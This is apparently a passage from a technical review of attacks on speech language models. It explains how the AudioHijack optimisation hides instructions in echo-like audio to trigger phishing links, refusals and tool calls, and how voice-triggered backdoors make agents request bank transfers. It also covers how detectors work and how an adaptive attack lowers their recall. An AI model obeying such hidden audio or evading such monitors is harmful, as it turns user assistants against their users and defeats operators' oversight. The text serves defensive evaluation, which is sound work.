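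wₜₖ = exp((gₖ − dₜₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((gᵢ − dₜᵢ)/τ)

Here dₜₖ is the distance from the encoder's vector to entry k, gₖ is random noise, and τ controls how evenly the weights spread. (The formula as Chen and colleagues print it takes the logarithm of a negative number, but their description, which uses the negative distances as scores, leads to this one.)

With τ set to 1 and the noise left out, two entries at distances of 1.0 and 1.2 have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If a change in the sound brings the farther entry to 1.1, the weights become 0.525 and 0.475. The nearest entry is still the same, so the hard choice doesn't change, but the shift in the weights gives the attacker a direction to follow. AudioHijack uses the weights only to compute the gradient. It makes a hard choice when it computes the model's output, so the optimisation works with discrete tokens like those in normal use.

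The attacker's ignorance of the request is the next problem. A recording optimised for "summarise this" may fail when the user asks who is speaking. AudioHijack therefore averages the error over many training requests c:

L_adv = average over c of −log P(r | x̂, c)

Chen and colleagues also looked at the attention weights. In successful attacks the reply drew more on the adversarial audio, while in failed ones the user's request took that attention away. So they added a term that pulls attention back:

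L_att = max(κ − W, 0)

W is the total attention from each token of the attacker's text to the audio, averaged over those tokens and over the model's layers and attention heads. The term is positive while W is below the threshold κ and zero once W reaches it, so it then stops competing with the other aims.

The last problem is audibility. AudioHijack's echo-like filtering works on short frames of the carrier, with filters that start out as the echo of a real room. A penalty keeps the result close to the carrier x with that natural echo δ₀ applied:

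L_pen = ‖x̂ − x ∗ δ₀‖

The asterisk stands for convolution, the operation that applies an echo to a sound.

The complete objective is

L_total = L_adv + α · L_pen + β · L_att

where α and β set how much the penalty and the attention term count against the main aim. L_adv alone would do for an attacker who knows the request and doesn't care about noise. The penalty works against it, since every departure from natural echo costs something, while the attention term should help it, at least with requests that the attacker didn't foresee.

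### Results on 13 models

The 13 models have between two and nine billion weights. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the recording, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, delivering a phishing link, taking on another persona and misusing a tool. Each of the five kinds that don't involve tools had two target texts. Each test used 100 new requests, including some typed and some spoken by real people.

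Averaged over the models, the attacker's text appeared in 89% to 95% of replies, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the misbehaviour itself occurred in 84% to 94%. Chen and colleagues' main result, a range of 79% to 96%, also includes tool calls, which produced both the lowest and the highest averages. The tool-call averages cover only three models because the other ten were not set up to use tools.

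Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the three, ignored 94% of the spoken questions in Hou and colleagues' test, but AudioHijack made it run the attacker's tool call in 78% to 92% of trials, depending on the call. Resistance to spoken commands is therefore not evidence of resistance to optimised audio. The model may have learned to ignore commands in a recording, but AudioHijack gives no command that the model could recognise as coming from the recording.

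The length of the user's request made little difference, though results dropped slightly when it was longer than 100 tokens. Results varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the different speakers and recording conditions.

To find out what makes the attack work on new requests, they compared four versions on Voxtral-Mini. Audio optimised for one pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, caused the intended misbehaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new requests. Audio optimised for many requests did so in more than 77% of trials for every misbehaviour they targeted. The attention term raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points when the audio was optimised for one pair, but by only 1 to 14 points when it was optimised for many requests.

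Variety in the training requests thus accounts for most of the attack's ability to generalise, and the attacker doesn't need much of it. With 50 requests instead of 100, injection and behaviour rates both stayed above 85%. With 20, the injection rate was still at least 81% and the behaviour rate at least 64%. Chen and colleagues take the shift in attention as direct evidence of why the attack generalises. But attention to the audio also rose during optimisation when the term was absent, so some of the shift may be a by-product of the attack succeeding. The modest gain in the version trained on many requests is consistent with this.

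Their two rates don't measure whether the user also got the summary, so it's unclear how suspicious the reply would look. An assistant that summarises the meeting correctly and adds a security warning with a link is more dangerous than one that outputs only the link.

### Where the attack falls short

SpeechGPT was the only model that mostly resisted AudioHijack. The attacker's text appeared in 23% to 57% of its replies, and the misbehaviour followed in 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this resistance to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens. The other two models that use discrete tokens, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300. The language model receives the sound only as these tokens, so a small vocabulary gives an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

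The explanation is sensible, but it rests on comparing one model with two others that differ from it in many ways besides vocabulary. Even if it is correct, a small vocabulary is an unattractive defence, because coarse tokens discard acoustic detail that a user may want the model to use, and a success rate of up to 42% is still high for an attack on an assistant.

VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni showed a milder form of resistance. They produced the injected falsehood very often, but were more likely than other models to correct it in the next sentences. The optimisation controls only the attacker's text, and the model then continues according to its training. This tends to work against the attacker when the text is a false claim, because the model has learned the facts, but it helps when the text agrees to an instruction, because the model has learned to carry out a task after generating text that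 agrees to it.

Long recordings weaken the attack more generally. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds in recordings of company earnings calls to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, respond that it heard nothing.

| Length of recording | Share altered | Injection rate | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 8.3% | 100% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 5% | 95% | 76% |
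| 7 minutes | 3.6% | 82% | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 2.8% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 66% | 58% |

This is probably because the model's attention is split between the altered part and a growing amount of ordinary audio. At three minutes, the attacker's text still appeared every time, but in 15% of trials the judges did not find that the reply as a whole did what the attacker intended. The model may have said that the recording was empty and then discussed it anyway.

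When Chen and colleagues altered 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording, the behaviour rate rose to 89%. Those 30 seconds were 5% of the audio, the same share as 15 seconds of a five-minute recording, where the rate was only 76%. So the attacker gains from having more sound to adjust, not only from altering a larger share. Tests on Voxtral-Mini with short carriers also suggest this. The behaviour rate could be as low as 63% with 7.5 seconds of audio, but was at least 75% with ten seconds.

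These tests stopped at ten-minute recordings because the graphics processors ran out of memory, so they don't show how well the attack would work on an hour-long meeting. Extending the table's trend to an hour would suggest a weak attack, but an attacker could alter several minutes of audio instead of 15 seconds. Computing time grew more slowly than recording length, from 32 minutes for the one-minute recording to 107 minutes for the ten-minute one. Tests of a meeting assistant should use recordings as long as those its users upload, and vary how much of each recording the attacker may change.

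### From words to a tool call

Chen and colleagues gave three models four tools, which could search the web, download a file, list calendar entries and send email. The attacker's text was either the tool call itself, in the JSON format that the software around the model recognises and runs, or a sentence in which the model agrees to do something. In the second case, the model still had to write the call on its own. The table gives the share of trials in which the right tool ran with the attacker's arguments.

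| Action | Form of the attacker's text | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finished call | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Web search | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| File download | Finished call | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| File download | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| Read calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

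A finished tool call usually works better than a sentence asking for one, and the difference is largest for downloads. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because developers have trained these models too heavily on structured output. Another, simpler reason is that a finished call completes the attack as soon as the model outputs it, whereas with a sentence the model still has to get the web address and format right.

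The calendar attack can't use a finished call, because the email has to contain entries that the model sees only after reading the calendar. The attack therefore depends on the model moving from one tool to the next by itself. Voxtral-Mini's behaviour rate is low (0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59) because the model attempted the calls in only 63% of trials. If it had attempted them in 96% of trials, as Ultravox-v5 did, the product would have been 0.89. The attacker's text appeared in 89% of Voxtral-Mini's replies, so in at least 26% of trials the model wrote the text but didn't complete an attempt.

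Chen and colleagues describe the model's habit of asking the user before it sends the email as modest resistance, which seems right. The habit comes from the model's training, and the surrounding software does not enforce it. It appeared with the two-step action but did little to prevent web searches and downloads, which the model attempted in at least 95% of trials. The model may also have read the calendar before it asked about the email.

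Nobody answered the question in these tests, so they don't show how many users would say yes. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service product that obtains spoken confirmation before it changes an address or issues a refund. Spoken confirmation travels through the same channel as the attack, so someone whose sound reaches the caller's microphone might also be able to supply it.

*Voice Agents* also distinguishes between producing a tool call, dispatching it and establishing what happened afterwards. The three factors cover only the first two steps. They don't show whether an email provider would deliver the message or a phone would install the downloaded file, so anyone testing a finished product has to check these outcomes separately. Chen and colleagues ran the models themselves, with access to all the weights, and commercial agents may behave differently.

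### Requests that the model should refuse

In a jailbreak, the user has to overcome the model's refusal training. A third party hijacking the assistant usually doesn't, because the assistant is supposed to do things like send emails and open web pages. Chen and colleagues note that a hijacked reply can comply with every safety policy and still harm the user. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing harmful content and following instructions are distinct behaviours, and that both can be weaker outside the text channel. A model might therefore answer a spoken request that it would refuse in writing, but follow other commands less reliably when they are spoken.

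The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of benchmark for refusals. JALMBench and AJailBench convert written test requests into synthetic speech to see whether refusal training on text carries over to speech. AJailBench, Jailbreak-AudioBench and Chat-Audio Attacks vary how a request sounds, for instance by changing its pitch, speed, accent or emotional tone, to see whether the model's safety behaviour changes. All four benchmarks measure what a user can get out of a model by speaking to it. Hou and colleagues found that, among their five models, those with better scores on a written safety test also resisted injected audio better, but five models are too few to justify using a refusal benchmark in place of a test with altered recordings.

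## Testing whether an attack reaches deployed systems

Most of the success rates reported so far come from sound files that researchers fed directly into a model on their own computers. A deployed service puts several obstacles between the file and the model, and an attack has to get past all of them. Let L mean that the attack succeeds in the laboratory, S that it succeeds on the service, and A that it still succeeds when a loudspeaker plays it. The share of trials that pass every stage is

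P(L, S, A) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(A | L, S)

where each factor counts only the trials that passed the earlier stages. Three factors of 80% leave 51%. Readers of a paper need to know which factor a success rate describes, because a rate for one of the later stages is easy to mistake for the success rate of the whole attack.

### Finding the obstacle that stops an attack

It is better to start with an attack file that works locally and add one obstacle at a time, using the clean recording as a control at every step. If a tester goes straight from the file to the finished product and the attack fails, they won't know why.

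| Obstacle | How to test it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | Send files that work on a local model to the service | An ordinary answer, or the attacker's text with mistakes, such as a wrong link |
| Hidden prompts | Repeat the local test with other system prompts and tool formats, then with the operator's own | The attacker's text appears, but no tool runs |
| Compression | Encode and decode the file with the product's codec and sampling rate | Success drops before anyone has played the sound |
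| Loudspeaker | Play the file on several devices at the same measured volume | The attack works on a good loudspeaker but not on a phone |
| Room | Keep the devices and change the distance and the room | Success falls with distance or differs between rooms |
| Microphone | Compare the raw recording with the audio that the device passes on | The raw recording works, but the processed audio doesn't |

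In published tests, attacks have worked much less often on models whose weights the attacker didn't have. In six pairings of Whisper models, segments that muted one model muted no recordings on the other, and the overlong-output attack transferred to another speech LLM in at most 13% of trials. When an attack fails to transfer, the model usually gives an ordinary answer, so the tester can't tell from the answer how close the attack came. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can check whether the attack made the wanted output more likely, even if another output was still likelier.

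Hidden prompts matter most for tool calls, because the model has to write a call in the format that the operator's software recognises. An attack optimised for another format may put the intended words into the reply without triggering a call. Such an attack would have a high injection rate but a low behaviour rate. The operator's testers should use the real prompt, since an attacker may guess or obtain it.

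Codecs such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to hear, which is where an attacker would like to hide a perturbation. MP3 compression weakened the overlong-output attack. Its effect on AudioHijack, which makes a speech LLM follow a third party's instructions, is less clear. Chen and colleagues resampled, filtered and otherwise altered their adversarial audio to test whether a detector could then recognise it, but they don't report how often the attack still worked on the altered copies.

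Playback through the air combines the last three obstacles. A phone's small loudspeaker reproduces low frequencies poorly, the walls add echoes, and the microphone adds noise, to which the device's software then applies noise reduction. To separate these effects, a tester can record the playback next to the loudspeaker, at the device's usual distance, and after the device's own processing, then feed all three recordings into the local model.

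Playback in a room could be a particular problem for AudioHijack, which disguises its changes as echo. Its filters change every fifth of a second, and a real room would add its own echo, so the model would receive a mixture that the optimisation did not include. An attacker could allow for this by optimising over many simulated rooms, as earlier attacks on speech recognisers did.

The device also has to be listening, which for most assistants means someone has just said the wake word or pressed a button. Many devices subtract their own playback from the microphone signal, so a podcast playing on a smart speaker may reach that speaker's model much weaker than the same podcast playing on a television across the room.

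### AudioHijack on services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial audio computed on local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini also affects commercially hosted models. They sent the audio to a version of Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and to Voxtral-Mini and the larger Voxtral-Small, both hosted by Mistral. Voxtral-Small uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini, but its language model has 24 billion weights instead of 3 billion. The table gives the behaviour rates.

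| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivers a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These are values of P(S | L), not of P(S). For each misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues chose 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model and repeated only those on the service. Suppose 90% of all trials succeed locally, which is about the average for AudioHijack on the models other than SpeechGPT. If 52% of those also succeed on the service, then

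0.90 × 0.52 ≈ 0.47

of all trials succeed at both stages. Some of the remaining 10% might work on the service despite having failed locally, so the overall rate on the service lies between 47% and 57%. For phishing links on Voxtral-Small, the same calculation gives 13% to 23%.

Choosing successful trials gives the experiment an advantage that a real attacker lacks, because each trial combines a piece of audio with a user's request. An attacker can test audio files and discard those that fail, but can't choose what the user will ask.

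These models draw their tokens partly at random, so some of the 50 chosen trials would have failed if Chen and colleagues had run them again on the local model. Part of the drop from 100% may therefore come from this randomness rather than from the service. A second local run would have shown how large that part is, but they report no such run.

The samples are also small. With 50 trials, a measured rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 65%, and a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 26%. The difference between Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small on phishing links is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two smaller models on the same task may be.

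The behaviour rate, averaged over the six kinds of misbehaviour, is about 72% on the hosted Voxtral-Mini and 45% on Voxtral-Small. Chen and colleagues suggest that phishing is affected most because the attack has to produce an exact link. A refusal counts as a success however the model words it, but one wrong character breaks a link.

A rate of 45% on a language model that the attacker never used is still high compared with the failed transfers between Whisper models. The shared encoder probably explains much of it, since it gives both Voxtral models the same representation of the sound. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on services whose encoder the attacker doesn't have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AudioHijack transfers poorly between models, especially between different families, but give no rates for such cases.

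The tool-call test reproduced only part of a real product. Chen and colleagues supplied the same tool definitions and sampling settings as in their local tests. They didn't know how each service formats the definitions for its model, but the attack still worked in 58% and 65% of the selected trials on the two smaller models. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact format. However, the results combine all tool calls into one rate, so it's unclear whether the successes were mostly web searches or also included the more harmful theft of calendar entries.

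Providers can replace a hosted model without changing its name, and the names of both Mistral models end in "latest". A tester should therefore record the date of each test and repeat the test after updates. If an attack fails after an update, the attacker may only need to recompute the audio, which is possible whenever the provider also publishes the new weights.

### How the companies responded

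Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral and sent both companies example attacks. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack Your AI Voice Chatbot* reports that Mistral did not respond to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft did reply to the magazine, thanking the researchers and describing the study as based on "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers usually build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection.

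Microsoft describes the experiment accurately. Chen and colleagues call the three models production-grade agents in one place and simple voice agents in another, and they say they did not examine integrated platforms or devices. However, Microsoft gives no evidence in its statement that the additional protection would stop the attack. It also leaves that protection to developers, who may not know that an ordinary recording can start a tool call.

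### Playing the attack through the air

Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack on commercial models by sending altered files through the companies' programming interfaces. This represents cases where a user gives an assistant an altered file or an agent fetches one by itself. Chen and colleagues did not test Futurism's claim that a podcast or video playing in the background could hijack a nearby phone or smart speaker, and they list tests on real devices as future work. Futurism also calls the sounds inaudible, which is misleading because AudioHijack alters sound within the range of hearing and makes the changes resemble echo.

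Playing the audio through a loudspeaker no more than a metre away reduced the success of two attacks on speech translation, in some tests by about half. Greater distances should weaken such attacks further. In open space, sound falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, or by 20 · log₁₀(d) decibels between one metre and d metres. A phone that is ten decibels louder than the person speaking when it is one metre away would be only about as loud as that person from three metres. The segment that makes Seamless leave speech untranslated succeeded 40% of the time at the higher of those two levels and 10% at the lower. Reflections from walls make the real loss smaller, but they also blur the sound. The attacker can turn up the volume to compensate, but people in the room may notice.

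These figures can't be applied directly to speech LLMs, which have different encoders and tasks. Making a translator repeat the source language also requires only a small change to the output, whereas triggering a tool call requires an exact sequence of tokens. Attackers can also deliver ordinary spoken commands at frequencies near or above the limit of human hearing. This depends on how the microphone handles those frequencies, so it needs separate tests.

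For a playback test to be useful, researchers need to report the loudspeaker and microphone, the distance between them, the volume at the microphone, the room, and whether the user was talking during playback. They also need to play the clean carrier recording through the same equipment. If the model can't transcribe that recording in the same room, a failed attack there is little evidence of the model's security.

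### Backdoors that an attacker plants in training

All the attacks so far exploit models that nobody has tampered with. An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule in the weights that makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger is present and work normally otherwise. The attacker might be an insider, a compromised model provider or someone who corrupts the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. The attacker doesn't need to compute adversarial audio, because the model has learned to respond to the trigger.

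*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier backdoors that respond to ultrasonic tones, birdsong, footsteps or the acoustics of a particular room. In one from 2024, Bartolini and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper so that environmental sounds led to transcripts of varying length. Voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sound, can weaken that attack because its trigger isn't speech. In most of these attacks, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the recording while the victim is using the model, which brings back some of the difficulties of playback.

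Krčo and colleagues avoid this by using the victim's own voice as the trigger. Their backdoor works in two phases of fine-tuning. In the first, they train the model to transcribe and to identify the speaker at the same time, with the combined loss

ℒ = ℒ_ASR + λ · ℒ_spk

ℒ_ASR measures errors in the transcript, ℒ_spk measures errors in recognising which of 251 speakers is talking, and λ sets the weight of speaker recognition. The part that names the speaker is then removed, which restores the model's original structure. Speech LLMs are instead trained to write the speaker's label. In the second phase, the model trains on the victim's speech paired with the attacker's chosen output, mixed with other people's speech paired with normal transcripts.

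Krčo and colleagues' backdoor attack worked with only two minutes of the victim's real speech, supplemented with 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. Its success rate on Whisper medium was 90%, compared with 73% without the cloned speech. They tested the backdoor only on real recordings from other sessions, so the success rates don't depend on the model recognising a synthetic voice.

The first phase makes the speaker's identity much more prominent in the encoder's vectors, although even in a model trained without that phase, a simple classifier could pick out the victim from them with about 98% accuracy. Krčo and colleagues took 16 clips that triggered the backdoor in the two-phase model but not in a model trained only in the second phase. When they copied a single late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the other, the backdoor fired on 12 of the 16 clips, which is good evidence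 that the changed encoder helps to activate it.

In the main test, the backdoor replaces everything the victim says with a fixed phrase. The victim in these results is the actor Judi Dench. The table shows how often the phrase appeared for her, for other celebrities and for the speakers in FLEURS, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Fires on victim | Fires on other celebrities | Fires on FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS |
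|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA, is the most worrying case because its normal performance hardly drops. Whisper's error rate on FLEURS doubles, and an operator running a standard benchmark might notice. The two Qwen models produce the attacker's phrase on about a fifth to a quarter of FLEURS recordings, so testing on FLEURS would probably reveal the backdoor. On audiobooks and political speeches, they produce it in at most 4.3% of cases on average, so a small test on such recordings could miss it.

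The high rates also depend on the victim. For four other actors, the backdoor in Whisper medium fired on 50% to 68% of clips. The backdoor meant for Naomi Watts also fired on 10.9% of clips from the speakers whose voices were closest to hers. A tester could exploit this by including many voices in an audit, but an audit with a few randomly chosen speakers would probably miss the backdoor.

Krčo and colleagues simulated poor recording conditions rather than playing the speech in a room. The backdoor in Whisper medium fired on 81% of Dench's clips with added noise and 84% with moderate reverberation. Telephone quality, which keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, reduced the average to 53%. The standard deviation over the three training runs was 49 percentage points, so one run must have been close to 0% and another above 95%. An attacker therefore can't predict whether the backdoor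 will survive telephone audio, but can find out by testing the model before releasing it.

### From the victim's voice to a bank transfer

In another test, the backdoor kept the victim's words and added a request for a $5,000 transfer. Whisper medium added the request to 93.2% of Dench's clips and to 1.7% of other people's. Krčo and colleagues gave the transcripts to AI agents that controlled a simulated bank account. When a transcript contained the request, Anthropic's Claude Haiku made the transfer 47.9% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 57.3%, Claude Sonnet 70.8% and Claude Opus 82.3%.

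Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) reports that Opus paid about four times in five. As in the AudioHijack tests, this is a conditional rate. Multiplied by the share of clips to which Whisper added the request, it becomes

0.932 × 0.823 ≈ 0.77

for Opus and 0.45 for Haiku. The paper's abstract gives different figures, with 96.9% for adding the request and a maximum of 87.5% for carrying it out. Neither matches the detailed results, in which GPT-4o reached 94.8% with transcripts from the smaller Qwen model.

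The agents had little chance of detecting the attack from the transcript, because the request arrived as part of the user's own message. In an ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, the instruction comes from a document or recording that the agent could treat as less trustworthy. A bank that asked the customer to confirm the transfer on a separate screen would stop the attack, but the simulated account did not include this step.

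Changing what the victim says is harder. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper medium to add or remove a "not", and it did so correctly in 35% of suitable clips, compared with only 12.6% without the first phase of training. The error rate on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 19.7%. The victim might easily overlook one missing "not", but a model that transcribes everyone this badly would probably attract attention.

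### When a backdoor survives

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech can remove the backdoor by accident. Krčo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, and on celebrity speech with and without the victim. The table gives the share of the victim's clips that still triggered the backdoor.

| Model | Victim | Before | After VoxPopuli | After celebrity speech without victim | After celebrity speech with victim |
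|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Krčo and colleagues conclude that the threat is limited to models that operators deploy as supplied. Their results support this for Whisper but not for Qwen, where one of the two backdoors still largely worked after fine-tuning on data without the victim's voice. An operator who doesn't know who the victim is can't be sure that the fine-tuning data includes the victim's voice.

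Two methods of disguising the speaker's voice before it reaches the model worked at first. One changes the frequencies that give a voice its character, and the other transcribes the speech and resynthesises it in a different voice. With either, at most 13% of the victim's clips triggered the backdoor. But when the attacker added disguised speech to the training data, the rate returned to between 53% and 99%. Krčo and colleagues don't report whether other people's disguised speech also triggers the backdoor in these retrained models, so it is unclear whether the models recognise the victim or only the disguise.

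An operator can test a model from an outside supplier by comparing it with a copy obtained directly from the original developer. Both models transcribe the same recordings, including speech from people an attacker might target, such as executives with access to payments. Any output that depends on who is speaking is worth investigating. This comparison can't find a backdoor that the original developer planted, and it may miss one that responds to a voice missing from the recordings.

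### Attacks outside research

There seems to be no public evidence that any attack described here has had a real victim. The OECD's incident monitor classifies AudioHijack as an "AI Incident" with direct harm in its entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026). But a count of real attacks should not include this entry, because it describes only the research demonstration, names nobody who was harmed, and labels its explanation as AI-generated.

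The bank transfer in the backdoor study was also simulated. In an undated University of Richmond article, the computer scientist Doug Szajda says that attempts to trick commercial voice systems are still mainly proofs of concept. His example of elevator music that makes a phone dial an expensive number is hypothetical.

There are no known cases, but attempts may have gone unnoticed. A muted transcript or an odd answer looks like an ordinary model error, and an operator who deletes recordings after processing can't investigate later. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the original recording, the version of the model that processed it, and a log of its output and tool calls. If the recording repeatedly caused the same unwanted action and a clean copy did not, adversarial audio would be a likely explanation. To check for a backdoor, the investigator would have to run the same recording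 through a trusted copy of the model.

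## Detecting and cleaning adversarial audio

Operators would rather stop adversarial audio before the model acts on it, because investigating afterwards can't undo a tool call. A detector flags suspicious recordings and leaves the rest unchanged, so it inconveniences only the users whose recordings it flags by mistake. Cleaning alters every recording to try to destroy whatever an attacker has added, so it can make the output slightly worse for everyone.

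### Four detectors against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on their own attack. The simplest, self-review, gives the model the user's instruction and the model's own answer, then prompts it to check whether the answer reflects an injected command. Self-review caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It did best on openly malicious answers and almost never caught answers that refused the request or claimed that the recording was empty. Such answers can look genuine, and the model can't check whether the recording really is empty because the review prompt doesn't include it.

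Masking relies on the fragility of adversarial audio, which often stops working after slight damage. The detector hides some of the audio tokens from the model and measures how much the output probabilities change:

D = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

P is the model's distribution over output tokens for the complete recording, and Q is the distribution with part of the recording masked. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean recording, was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much of the recording Chen and colleagues masked. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the operator sets the threshold so that the detector misses attacks at the same rate as it flags clean recordings, both error rates are between 21% and 36%.

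Masking less of the audio worked better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence in adversarial audio, which reduces the effect of masking. But the detector relies on attacks being fragile, so masking should change their output more than usual, whereas overconfidence should make it change less. They don't say whether the attacks scored higher or lower than clean audio, so a tester who repeats the experiment should look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

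WaveGuard, an older detector for speech recognisers, distorts a recording and checks whether the transcript changes. Chen and colleagues tried four distortions: coarser rounding of the sample values, a change of sampling rate, filtering, and rebuilding the speech from a compact description of its spectrum. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four, probably because the distortions don't remove AudioHijack's echo-like changes. WaveGuard normally counts changed characters, which doesn't suit free-form answers, so Chen and colleagues compared output probabilities instead, a signal they consider unstable. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how WaveGuard performs on plain transcription.

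The most successful detector uses the model's attention. For each attention head in each layer, it subtracts the generated tokens' attention to the user's request from their attention to the recording. AudioHijack pulls attention towards the recording, so this difference is unusual in attacked conversations. Chen and colleagues compressed the differences into a few numbers and trained a linear classifier on them to separate attacks from clean recordings. The classifier caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (precision).

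This detector needs the model's internal attention weights, so a company that rents a model through an API usually can't run it. It also works on tokens the model has already generated, so the operator has to hold back the answer and any tool calls until the check finishes. The classifier was trained on AudioHijack's examples, and Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* that detectors trained on known attacks do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

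### The price of avoiding detection

An adaptive attack is one redesigned to evade a defence. AudioHijack's attention term, which pulls the model's attention to the recording up to a threshold κ, also strengthens the signal that the detector uses. Chen and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive attack that lowered κ from 0.015 to 0.01. The behaviour rate fell by at most ten percentage points, while the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69.

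Suppose that the original attack succeeds in 90% of trials and the weakened one in 80%, and that the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. The share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection is then

original: 0.90 × (1 − 0.93) ≈ 0.06

weakened: 0.80 × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.25

The weaker attack is thus about four times as useful against a model with this detector, but the original attack is better against a model without it. An attacker who doesn't know whether the operator inspects attention has to guess which version to use, which helps the operator somewhat.

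Chen and colleagues tested only one weakened version. An attacker who optimises the audio for many requests could remove the attention term completely and lose little, although the classifier would probably still catch some of these attacks. An attacker who knows the classifier could also add its score to the objective and search for audio that fools both the model and the classifier. Recall could therefore fall below 0.69.

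*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) detects adversarial audio in speech recognisers using the probabilities the model assigns to possible output tokens at each step. It measures, for example, how evenly the probabilities are spread and how much they change from one step to the next. Adversarial examples that evaded the detector were much noisier than ordinary adversarial examples, which made them easier to detect by filtering. A detector can thus be useful even if attackers can evade it, provided that evasion makes the attack weaker or easier to hear.

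### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service processes a million recordings and 1,000 of them contain an attack. Self-review catches 280 of the attacks. It also flags 4% of the 999,000 clean recordings, which is about 40,000. The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(attack | alarm) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is the share of attacks caught, f is the share of clean recordings flagged and π is the share of recordings that contain an attack. With r = 0.28, f = 0.04 and π = 0.001, the result is 0.7%. If employees spent a minute on each alarm, they would need about 670 hours to find the 280 attacks.

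The table applies the same calculation to the other detectors. For masking, it uses the best result, an error rate of 21% for both attacks and clean recordings. Chen and colleagues report precision and recall for the attention classifier rather than a false-alarm rate. If they tested equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, the false-alarm rate is 0.93 × 0.02/0.98, or 1.9%, for the original attack and 7.7% for the weakened one.

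| Detector | Attacks caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 280 | 40,000 | 0.7% |
| Masking | 790 | 210,000 | 0.4% |
| Attention, original attack | 930 | 19,000 | 4.7% |
| Attention, weakened attack | 690 | 77,000 | 0.9% |

The same detector's precision thus falls from 0.98 in the laboratory to less than 0.05 on the service. False alarms rise between the last two rows, which is odd because an unchanged classifier would flag the same clean recordings whatever the attacker does. Chen and colleagues may have retrained the classifier on the weakened attack or used different clean recordings. If they retrained it, a classifier that had never seen the weakened attack might do worse.

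For half the alarms to be correct at a recall of 0.93, the detector could flag no more than 0.09% of clean recordings. Confirming a rate that low would require testing more than 3,000 clean recordings without a single false alarm, because a detector that raises none on n recordings could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that Llama-Guard-3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, also had a high false-alarm rate, although it caught many attacks by the stronger of two kinds of attacker.

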